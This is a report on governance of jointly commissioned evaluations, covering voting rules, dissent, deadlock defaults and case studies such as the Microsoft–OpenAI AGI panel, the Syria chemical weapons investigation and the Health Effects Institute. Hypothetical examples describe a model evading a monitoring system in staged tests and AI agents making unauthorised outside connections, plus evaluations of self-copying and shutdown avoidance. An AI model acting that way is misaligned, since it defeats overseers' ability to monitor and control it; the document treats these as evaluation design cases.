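The two AI reports suggest that the main criticism of consensus, that it produces the weakest wording everyone can tolerate, is only partly right. The UN panel reached a broad consensus among 40 people from very different countries, and its preliminary report still warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its September press release said "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". No government had to approve either statement. The International AI Safety Report commits to very little in its sentence about progress to 2030, although no government could veto that text either. Some weak wording reflects honest uncertainty rather than compromise.

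Defenders of government approval reply that governments act on findings they have accepted. Morse and colleagues expect a report with governments' support to have more influence on policy, and Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. This is plausible, because a minister who has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later.

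Governments can approve a sentence because it commits them to nothing, and their acceptance then achieves little. The government that matters most may also refuse to take part. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and the United States voted against appointing the panel. If the panel's text had required unanimous approval, the United States could have blocked it. If the United States had refused to take part, acceptance by the other governments would have been worth much less.

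Sponsors' acceptance of a finding matters more when something specific depends on it, such as compensation for a break-in or a decision to delay a model's release. Sponsors who accepted the terms of reference before testing will then find it harder to reject the conclusion, even if none of them can edit it.

### Ways to record a dissent

Whoever has the last word, a report can record the remaining disagreements in several ways.

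| Method | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Some contributors may disagree with parts of the report | Identifies neither the people nor the findings |
| Range of views in the main text | What the competing views are, and the reasons for them | Can hide how many people hold each view |
| Signed footnote at the disputed sentence | Who objects, and to what | Leaves little room for evidence |
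| Signed appendix | The objector's full argument | People who read only the summary will miss it |
| Footnote by a government | That government's official position | May reflect its interests more than the evidence |

A report should record dissents by experts separately from dissents by governments or companies. If a panel member argues that a test was too easy, readers can check the argument against the evidence. They can't do this when a government "does not associate itself" with a finding, because that reveals something about the government's politics and nothing about the test.

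Suppose a developer and a regulator jointly appoint three people to decide whether a monitoring system is good enough for a new model. The system misses 14 of 100 staged attempts by the model to evade it. All three accept that count. Two conclude the system is inadequate, while the third thinks the staged attempts were much harder to detect than real ones would be.

A panel that insisted on common wording might write that the system "performed well in many cases but could be improved". The developer could quote the first half of that sentence and the regulator the second, and neither would learn what the members really disagreed about. This version is more useful:

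> The system missed 14 of 100 staged attempts. Two members conclude that it is inadequate for release. One member disagrees because 11 of the 14 used methods that the model has not used outside this test.

The sponsors now know to find out how likely the model is to use those methods in practice. A panel that has to answer yes or no will also need a voting rule, but the members can write this passage before anyone votes.

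To keep dissents useful, the terms of reference could require each one to identify the disputed sentence, offer replacement wording and cite evidence. A low word limit would stop a determined member from filling the report with objections. The summary should mention any dissent about a headline finding, since many readers will read only the summary.

Having to sign a dissent can also discourage the people whose objections matter most. A panel member who works for a developer, or who lives under a government that punishes criticism, may prefer to stay silent. The secretariat could let such a member dissent anonymously and ask a neutral custodian to confirm that the objection came from a panel member. Readers couldn't check the objector's interests, so the report should state that the member asked for anonymity and give the reasons for the objection in full.

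## Voting, deadlock and the ending of a mandate

Panel members can explain their disagreement in a dissent, but sometimes the sponsors need a single yes or no from the panel. For example, a contract may end payments once a model reaches a certain level, or a law may allow a release only if the model's safeguards are adequate. The sponsors have to decide beforehand how the members' votes become a finding, what happens if the panel doesn't reach one, and who can close the panel before it answers.

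### Four decision rules

Under a unanimity rule, the panel reaches a finding only if every member agrees. A sponsor will struggle to call that finding biased, because its own appointee voted for it. But any one member can block a finding, and when the sponsors want opposite answers, at least one of their appointees will often want to block one.

A majority vote always produces a decision if the panel has an odd number of members and nobody abstains. No single member can block the decision, but a losing sponsor can claim that the chair and the other side's appointee joined forces against its appointee.

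With a deciding chair, the other members question witnesses and argue about the evidence, and the chair then decides alone. This gives the chair more power than a casting vote does. On a panel of three, a chair with a casting vote votes only when the other two disagree, which produces the same results as a majority vote. A deciding chair can also overrule the other two when they agree.

The members can instead write separate opinions, each with an answer and reasons, and issue no collective finding. Readers learn the most this way. But if a payment depends on the answer, the sponsors still need a rule for turning two yeses and a no into a decision.

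### How the rules perform with two partisan members

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold that two sponsors defined in advance, but the sponsors disagree about whether it has. Sponsor A's appointee votes yes 90% of the time, sponsor B's appointee votes no 90% of the time, and a neutral chair is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that all three vote independently, nobody abstains, and the truth doesn't affect how either appointee votes.

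Under unanimity, all three correctly vote yes in 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 7.2% of cases and wrongly vote no in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8%. The panel reaches no finding in the other 91%.

Under majority voting, the two appointees disagree in (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of cases, and the chair's vote decides. The chair is right in 80% of those, or 65.6% of all cases. Both appointees vote yes in another 9% of cases, which makes the panel right regardless of the chair's vote, and both vote no in the remaining 9%, which makes it wrong. The majority is therefore right in 65.6% + 9% = 74.6% of cases.

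| Rule | Right | Wrong | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 7.2% | 1.8% | 91% |
| Majority | 74.6% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Deciding chair | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The majority is right slightly less often than the chair alone because the appointees can outvote the chair in the 18% of cases where they agree with each other. In those cases the appointees are right only half the time, while the chair would be right 80% of the time. This lowers the majority's accuracy by 0.18 × 0.3, or 5.4 percentage points.

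This result assumes that the appointees ignore the evidence, which is probably too harsh. In the experiment with forensic psychologists, the experts' scores depended partly on which side had appointed them, but they still scored the offenders from the files. Suppose A's appointee votes yes 95% of the time when the true answer is yes and 70% when it is no, and B's appointee votes yes 30% and 5% of the time. The majority is then right in 82.9% of cases, slightly better than the chair alone. Requiring unanimity still produces no finding 76.5% of the time, but its findings are right 97% of the time. Sponsors who expect partisan but persuadable appointees have a reason to let them vote.

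The two biases also have to be about equally strong. If the appointees again ignore the evidence, but B's appointee votes no only 60% of the time, the majority is right in 82.4% of cases when the true answer is yes, which is the answer A wants, but in only 52.4% when it is no.

Sponsors who choose a majority vote or a deciding chair should still publish how each member voted, because some votes are stronger evidence than others. With the persuadable appointees, B's appointee votes yes 30% of the time when yes is correct and 5% of the time when it is not, a ratio of six. The ratio is four for the chair (80% against 20%) and about 1.4 for A's appointee. A yes from B's appointee, whose sponsor wanted a no, is the strongest evidence any of the three can give, and readers can't see it if the panel reports only that it voted "two to one".

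None of the rules corrects an error that all the members share, such as reliance on the same faulty test.

### Who gains from a deadlock

The default outcome is what happens under the agreement if the evaluator reaches no finding. In the first example, 91% of cases end in the default outcome when unanimity is required, so the sponsors should negotiate it at least as carefully as they negotiate the membership.

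A panel may have to decide whether a new model's safeguards are adequate for release when the developer wants to release it soon and the regulator would rather wait.

| If the panel reaches no finding | Who gains by blocking |
|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | The developer |
| The developer must wait | The regulator |
| The developer may release it with extra safeguards | Either side, depending on what the safeguards cost |
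| A substitute decides within 30 days | Whoever expects the substitute to be friendlier |

The wording of the question can determine what happens in a deadlock without anyone noticing. If the regulator can stop a release only when the panel agrees unanimously that the model is unsafe, a deadlock allows the release. If the developer can release the model only when the panel agrees unanimously that it is safe, a deadlock blocks the release, even if the members and the evidence are the same.

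Defaults also change how people vote. B's appointee in the first example voted "no" 90% of the time, but an appointee who knows that blocking a finding is enough may vote "no" every time. Under unanimity, the panel could then never reach the correct answer. It would wrongly agree on "no" in 2% of cases and reach no finding in the other 98%.

When a vote is deadlocked, it is safer to choose the default by asking which mistake would do more harm. If releasing a dangerous model would be worse than delaying a safe one, the developer should have to wait until somebody has determined whether the model is dangerous. Another option is a default that both sides dislike, such as delaying the release and charging the regulator a fee. Both sides would then want a finding, but their appointees might trade concessions to get one, whether or not it was correct.

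### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, a question on which they had opposed interests. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. The technology news site The Decoder reported in 2025 that, under the original deal, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by determining that the company had achieved AGI.

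OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) objects in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to supply one in 2023 with a second test, "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board would have to determine that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, which for Microsoft was $92 billion at the time. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, so OpenAI could not on its own declare this test met.

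By mid-2025 the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, were openly disagreeing. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its business, and Microsoft withheld it while pressing for the AGI clause to be removed.

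Under the compromise between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model.

Much still depended on the panel's answer. The terms below come from the joint announcement, as published by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025).

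| Term | Before AGI | After AGI | Who gains from a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues | Ends once the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Continue through 2030 at the latest | End once the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Continue | End | OpenAI |
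| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Apply | End once OpenAI declares AGI | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Continue through 2032 | Continue through 2032 | Neither |

Microsoft probably had the most to gain from the revenue share, which The Decoder put at 20%. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, each year without a verified declaration would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft, although the October terms spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced the conflict of interest. Ignoring tax, Microsoft would in effect recover $2.7 billion of a lost $10 billion through that stake, because OpenAI would keep the money.

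A deadlocked panel would have suited Microsoft. Blocking the panel could preserve its research rights only through 2030, but the announcement gave no similar cutoff for the revenue share. As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI would have had to keep paying indefinitely if the panel never reached a finding.

The published terms also set three different end points. The revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* AGI, the computing limits applied until OpenAI *declared* it, and the exclusive rights lasted simply until AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had then split, Microsoft might have been freed from the limits while still collecting its share. The full contract, which the companies did not publish, may have dealt with this.

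Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose the panel's membership or criteria either. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* noted that nobody outside knew who would choose the experts or how they would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged. The contract evidently contained some definition, but outsiders could not tell whether the experts could apply it.

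The secrecy matters because experts could reasonably have disagreed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following September, the model's score on ARC Prize's games depended heavily on the harness. A panel without an agreed test would have had to choose between the results from two harnesses, knowing that billions of dollars might depend on its choice.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement they had announced six months earlier. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but subject to a total cap, and Microsoft (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement did not mention the rights to research methods.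 Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the new terms removed the independent panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce that it had reached AGI.

There is no public sign that the panel ever formed. Neither company named a member, though they could have approached experts in private. The panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI had not publicly done so when the clause ended. There is also no evidence that the companies dropped the panel because it was unworkable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

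The April deal tied the payments to a fixed date instead of an event that experts would have to recognise. A fixed date is often the best solution when sponsors only need to divide money. It doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a model is dangerous, because the model could become dangerous before or after any agreed date.

### The Syria investigation

The Microsoft-OpenAI panel ended before it began work. An investigation into chemical attacks in Syria did report its findings, but one of its sponsors then stopped it. In August 2015, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to identify who was behind the attacks. Until then, the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had examined whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

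Governments with opposed interests jointly commissioned this investigation. Russia was an ally of the Syrian government and the United States opposed it, but both supported the investigation and sat on the Council that received its reports. The Secretary-General appointed a three-person leadership panel, a head and two deputies, none of them from Russia or the United States.

In 2016 the investigators attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and a mustard gas attack to Islamic State. They named no culprit in several other cases because the evidence was too weak. The Council renewed the mandate that year. In October 2017 the investigators attributed another mustard gas attack to Islamic State and held the Syrian government responsible for the April release of the nerve agent sarin at Khan Sheikhoun, which killed dozens of people.

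Two days before that report was due, Russia cast the first veto, blocking a one-year extension proposed by the United States. Russia wanted to discuss the Khan Sheikhoun findings before voting, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. Its ambassador asked the Council to adjourn until 7 November, but the Council went ahead with the vote. According to the United Nations record, he assured the meeting that the vote would not affect the investigation's future.

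| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year extension, proposed by the United States | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | One-year extension, proposed by the United States | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November | 30-day extension, proposed by Japan | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

UN News (2017) explains that a negative vote from any of the five permanent members defeats a resolution, so Russia's vote alone was enough each time. On 16 November, the Council also rejected a rival draft for a one-year extension. The mandate expired at midnight the next day.

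Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia rejected the legitimacy of the findings and argued that the investigation needed substantial reform. A sponsor can reasonably question an evaluator's methods or want to read a report before renewing a mandate. But Japan's draft would have extended the investigation for only 30 days and, according to the United Nations summary, also asked the Secretary-General for proposals on its structure and methods within 20 days. Russia vetoed that draft too. It is hard to believe that methods were Russia's only concern, although even a short extension would have kept the existing investigators in place.

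Whether sponsors should vote on renewal before or after a report is harder to settle. Voting before it risks renewing an evaluator whose work turns out to be poor, but voting afterwards lets a displeased sponsor punish the finding by ending the mandate, and the evaluator knows this while writing. The threat evidently did not stop the investigators who blamed the Syrian government two days after the first veto, with three weeks of their mandate left.

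The published findings stood despite the vetoes, but no international body could now name the perpetrators of new attacks. In April 2018 another chemical attack killed dozens of people in the town of Douma. In June the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself attribute attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and no member state has a veto. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its first findings in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The team did not blame the Syrian air force for the Douma attack until January 2023.

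### Protecting an evaluation from early closure

Russia could end the investigation by vetoing its renewal, because the mandate lapsed unless the Council voted to extend it. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, the United States could have used the same veto rule to protect the investigation. AI sponsors can get similar protection by agreeing that an evaluation runs for its full term and that no sponsor can end it alone.

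An evaluator's term should extend well past the date its report is due. If the report is due at 12 months and the mandate ends then too, a sponsor that expects bad news needs to delay the work by only a few weeks for the mandate to expire before the report is finished. An 18-month mandate leaves time for late evidence and corrections. The sponsors could rule out a second term or decide on one before anyone has seen a draft. The UN's AI panel lacks this protection.

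A long term can also leave the sponsors stuck with an incompetent evaluator. The agreement could let the appointing authority replace the evaluator for listed reasons, such as serious misconduct or a concealed conflict of interest, but not because a sponsor disliked a finding. The authority would appoint a successor to finish the work, so a sponsor could not use a complaint to end the evaluation.

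These rules offer no protection when all the sponsors want to stop. Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their panel together, which they were entitled to do because the question concerned their own contract. Two developers that jointly commissioned a safety evaluation might do the same after an early result embarrassed them both. If the public has an interest in the answer, closing the evaluation early should also require the consent of someone other than the sponsors. The appointing authority could also take on this role.

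The agreement can limit obstruction by delay if it sets deadlines for naming members, supplying records, voting and publishing. If a developer misses the deadline for its records, the evaluator proceeds without them and reports what it didn't see.

The agreement also has to cover resignations. If A's appointee in the original example resigned the day before the vote, B's appointee and the chair would agree only 26% of the time. If any finding needs two votes, the panel would deadlock in the other 74% of cases, which would benefit A if the default outcome favoured it. The chair should be able to decide alone when a member leaves that late.

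For an ordinary deadlock, the sponsors can name a substitute decision-maker in the original agreement. The OPCW became a substitute in Syria only after a gap of seven months, and its members had to win a vote first. A substitute named at the start can begin at once if it does not need the blocking sponsor's consent and a custodian has kept copies of the evidence for it. The chair is the simplest choice. In the first example, a panel that tries for unanimity and lets the chair decide if it fails is right 80% of the time, as often as the chair alone, because every unanimous finding includes the chair's vote. Trying for unanimity takes some time but may bring out arguments that the chair would otherwise have missed.

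The last safeguard is a duty to publish what the evaluator found before closure. The Syria investigators could report on Khan Sheikhoun because their mandate still had three weeks to run after the first veto. An AI evaluator whose access ends the day a sponsor withdraws would not have that extra time. If the sponsor may leave silently, as developers could in METR's pilot study, readers may never learn that it withdrew.

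A better agreement would have the evaluator deposit its provisional findings with the custodian every month. If the evaluation ended early, the custodian would publish the latest version after 30 days, which gives the sponsors time to respond and to request narrow redactions. The closing notice could be short:

> The evaluation ended on 3 March, when Sponsor A withdrew. By then the evaluator had examined 7 of the 10 agreed systems and found unauthorised activity in 2. Sponsor A has not responded to either finding.

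Provisional findings will sometimes be wrong, and a developer could suffer for a suspicion that another month's work would have cleared up. The notice should identify which findings the evaluator had checked and which it had not. A sponsor that withdraws because of an unchecked finding can still correct it by letting the evaluator finish.

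## Handling a finding that a sponsor disputes

A sponsor that stays to the end of an evaluation may still dispute the result's facts, method or interpretation, or the evaluator's fairness. Each objection needs a different procedure. Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's AI agents made 12 unauthorised connections to outside computers in a month, and concludes that the developer's monitoring is inadequate.

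| Dispute | What the developer might argue | Procedure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Three of the 12 connections had permission | Check the records and correct the draft | The evaluator |
| Method | Repeated attempts to reach one computer should count once | Discussion between experts, then a reanalysis if they still disagree | The evaluator, with the new team's result published alongside |
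| Interpretation | A few brief connections don't make the monitoring inadequate | Print the developer's reply beside the finding | Readers, or a panel vote if something depends on the answer |
| Fairness | The evaluator was negotiating for a job with the regulator | Complaint to the appointing authority | The appointing authority |

Sponsors have a reason to mislabel their objections. A developer that calls an unwelcome judgement a "factual error" may get the evaluator to rewrite it, and one that can't fault the results may attack the evaluator's fairness. Because an evaluator with a conflict of interest may still have reached the correct results, an appointing authority that upholds a complaint about fairness should order a reanalysis by a new team rather than change the finding.

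### An institute that answers to a regulator and an industry

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has dealt with disputes like these since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry fund it together. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) traces the institute's origins to a 1977 law that made vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the companies distrusted each other, which led to what Greenbaum, then the institute's president, called "dueling, defensive science".

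The sponsors have the most influence when the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the Health Effects Institute's board and help set the priorities in its five-year research plan. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve the members. Under the institute's conflict-of-interest policy, the board also checks what prospective members have disclosed.

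At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), the Research Committee chooses studies through open competition and oversees them. Its involvement ends when the researchers submit their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains that the institute publishes the report and commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative, and that sponsors take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the research.

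People who have chosen a study and supervised it for years have a reason to defend it, so it is useful to have others review the results. A jointly commissioned AI evaluator could do this by having one group approve the test plan and another review the finished report.

The institute also takes no positions on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would read any later result as support for a position the institute had already taken.

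### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

In 1993, the Harvard Six Cities Study reported on 8,111 adults whom researchers had followed for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A 1995 study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, it found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

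In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies to set a new national limit on fine particles. Critics argued that the researchers might not have fully accounted for smoking or inactive lifestyles, or that a few years of pollution measurements couldn't represent long-term exposure. Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists wanted the original data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it complete access to the data.

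The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how a nine-member expert panel chose the new team through an open competition, to which 13 teams applied. The panel first judged the teams' competence and then looked for conflicts, such as having advocated on the particle limit, worked closely with the original researchers or written part of the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

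The institute included critics in the oversight of the project. Suresh Moolgavkar, who had published criticisms of the evidence, sat on the expert panel, and a separate advisory board included people from the EPA, Mobil and the United Auto Workers union. That made it harder for either side to complain later that the team had ignored its questions.

The parties signed an agreement on the data in March 1998. The original researchers kept ownership of the data, and the new team worked with it in a dedicated, secure computing facility. Neither the team nor the institute could share the data without the original researchers' written consent, and they had to return or destroy every copy at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and commented on the plan but did none of the reanalysis. They also had the right to comment on the results, and the institute printed their comments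 in the same volume.

The work had two parts. In the first, auditors checked a sample of the original records, and the team repeated the original calculations. The auditors found a few errors in how the studies had coded or included participants, none of which materially changed the results. The team calculated a relative risk of 1.28 for the Six Cities Study, compared with 1.26 originally, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17.

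In the second part, the team tested whether the results depended on the original researchers' choices. Most alternatives made little difference, including adding marital status or lung function. Some did matter:

- **Sulphur dioxide.** When the team included this gas in its models, the link between fine particles and deaths became weaker.
- **Neighbouring cities.** Cities near one another tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they don't provide fully independent evidence. Allowing for this also weakened the link. Reviewers warned, however, that the adjustment might have gone too far for pollutants that spread across whole regions, as fine particles do.
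- **Changes over time.** Pollution had declined during the Six Cities Study. Taking this into account reduced the estimated effect of particles substantially, but it remained statistically significant.
- **Education.** The link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

The team concluded that more than one pollutant might have caused the extra deaths. The reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind could establish cause and effect.

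### How far the dispute ended

The reanalysis largely settled whether the original researchers had recorded their data and done their calculations correctly. It also settled much of the argument about method, because critics could see the results of different choices. But it made interpretation more complicated, since sulphur dioxide now seemed to explain part of the effect.

New evidence did more to settle that question. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that a longer analysis of the American Cancer Society data confirmed the risk and suggested that heart disease deaths might be much higher than previously thought. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* notes that many later studies also confirmed the Six Cities findings.

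Critics kept complaining about access because the participants' records stayed confidential. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes aggressive scrutiny from Congress and the EPA on the grounds that the study was "secret science". A reanalysis by a trusted team can satisfy people who wanted an independent check of the numbers, but not those who insist on checking the numbers themselves or who object mainly to the cost of the resulting rule.

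The reanalysis was also slow. Harvard asked for it in April 1997, and the institute published it in July 2000. Most AI developers would replace a disputed model in much less time.

### The institute's funding in 2025 and 2026

In 2000, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 makers of vehicles and engines. Its *HEI Sponsors* still describes its funding as typically balanced between these two sources, but the accounts in its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) only partly support that description.

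| Year to 30 June | EPA grants for air pollution research | EPA contracts for energy research | Industry contributions | Total revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $13.0 million | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.1 million | $5.3 million | $13.3 million | $15.7 million |

The EPA's grants for the main programme almost halved, while industry's contributions barely changed. Excluding the energy contracts, the EPA's share of the money from these two sources fell from 45% to 30%, but including them, it rose slightly, from 56% to 58%. The energy contracts pay for work on oil and gas development, so they don't restore the balance in the research that the EPA and the car makers have most often disagreed about.

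The institute also spent more than it received in both years. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million two years later, and donors had restricted the use of more than half of what remained.

The EPA has since renewed its support. HigherGov, a website that compiles US government spending records, lists a $15 million grant running from September 2025 to August 2030. That averages $3 million a year, more than the institute received in grants for the main programme in the year to June 2025. But the EPA's five-year grant in 2011 was $25 million, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011), so the new one is 40% smaller even before adjusting for inflation.

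A sponsor can also keep paying for research but stop using it. In early 2026, Cleanfax's *New EPA Budget at All-Time Low* cited an NBC News report that the EPA would no longer calculate the money saved by avoiding deaths and illness when it assessed rules on fine particles and ozone. Cleanfax is a cleaning-industry magazine reporting this second-hand, so it is weak evidence of the details. If the report is right, the joint institute can establish how harmful particles are, and one of its sponsors may still give that harm no dollar value when it assesses rules.

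### What opposing experts must write down in English courts

A reanalysis is expensive, but sponsors can often find out beforehand whether they need one. When each side in an English civil case has its own experts, the court can order the experts to talk to each other. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, the purpose of these discussions is to "agree and narrow issues", not to settle the case.

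The lawyers and their clients normally stay out of the discussion. The experts then write a joint statement covering what they agree on, what they dispute and briefly why, what could be done to resolve the disputes, and whether anyone has overlooked an important issue. They must sign it within seven days of the discussion, and the parties must receive it within another 14 days.

Several rules help the experts speak freely. They can sign the statement without their clients' permission, and nobody may refer to the content of their discussion at trial unless the parties agree. A point the experts agree on binds the parties only if the parties have expressly accepted that it will. An expert who significantly changes an opinion must explain why in the statement, which gives a client less reason to suspect a secret deal.

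The judge can organize the trial around the issues that remain in dispute. In one procedure, the experts give evidence together. The judge takes them through those issues in turn, asks each expert for an opinion and may invite them to question each other.

In the example with 12 connections, the developer's expert and the regulator's expert might agree that the log shows 12 attempts but disagree about whether six attempts to reach one computer count as one connection or six. The most useful part of their statement could be the action they suggest. If they suggest counting both ways, the evaluator can do that in an afternoon without a new team.

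Joint statements can also fail. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) describes a case in which the statement ran to 60 pages and did not narrow the issues. In another case, the experts may not have understood their professional duties, and in a third they were suspected of deliberately failing to do the exercise properly. Keoghs' *A hands off approach to joint Part 35 expert reports* quotes a judge who found only about 2 of the 41 questions put to the experts helpful. The judge complained that the parties had used the statement as a "proving ground" for their own cases.

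AI sponsors could avoid some of these problems by limiting the statement to a few pages and letting the experts write their own agenda. But sponsors have no judge to criticise an expert who behaves like an advocate, so the evaluator or the panel's chair would need the power to reject a useless statement and publish the reason.

### Eight weeks of discussion about AI risk

Even good discussions may not bring people closer to agreement. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why and to identify evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

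Half of the 22 participants were AI-risk experts worried about a catastrophe. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. Over the eight-week project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's estimate at more than 160 times the sceptics'.

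The researchers found little evidence that participants had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. The two groups mainly disagreed about the longer term and about how the world works, including how quickly large changes tend to happen. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

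The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that one of their best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. An evaluator's finding may therefore barely narrow a dispute about the distant future, even if both sides accept it.

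In 2025, the institute scored forecasts from a separate tournament it had held in 2022 and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI's progress. This counts against cautious short-term forecasts, but such forecasts explained little of the gap in the collaboration. Nobody appears to have published new estimates from the original 22 participants.

The exercise was about forecasts, and sponsors will usually find it easier to agree on what a model did last month, but it is still a good reason to put a time limit on discussion. If two experts have explained their disagreement clearly and neither has changed their mind, another month of discussion is unlikely to help, and the report can print both views.

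### A timetable for corrections and replies

An agreement between AI sponsors could allow five weeks from the draft to publication. On the first day, every sponsor would receive the same draft at the same time. If some sponsors are rivals, their confidential annexes would also go out that day.

The sponsors then have two weeks to propose factual corrections. For each one, the sponsor has to identify a sentence, offer new wording and cite a record that supports it. The evaluator decides every request in the third week and records its decisions in a log that it will publish with the report.

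| Draft | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 unauthorised connections" | Developer: change to 9 | Accepted | Records show permission for 3 |
| "The monitoring is inadequate" | Developer: change to "imperfect" | Rejected | This is a judgement, so it belongs in the developer's reply |
| "The alerts arrived promptly" | Regulator: add the delays | Accepted | Two alerts took more than a day |

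Publishing the log discourages sponsors from asking for changes they would be embarrassed to explain. If a correction involves a secret, the log can describe the correction's effect without giving the secret detail, much as the evaluators' 2026 contracts let them describe the effect of a redaction. After publication, the evaluator could follow the Health Effects Institute, which posts a dated, corrected version of a report and adds a separate errata page if the correction is substantive.

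Even valid corrections can bias a report if one sponsor knows much more than the others. Suppose a draft contains 100 findings, of which five are wrongly harsh on the developer and five wrongly lenient. The developer spots the harsh errors and gets them corrected, but it has no reason to mention the lenient ones, and the regulator hasn't seen the records that would reveal them. The published report has half as many errors as the draft, and all of them favour the developer. To counter this, the evaluator should use part of the correction period to recheck a random sample of findings that nobody has challenged.

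Experts discuss any disputes over method in the fourth week and sign a short joint statement. In the fifth week, each sponsor writes a reply within the same word limit. A neutral custodian can hold the replies until all have arrived, so that no sponsor can answer another's. The evaluator then prints each reply beside the finding it concerns, because few readers will look for it on a company's website.

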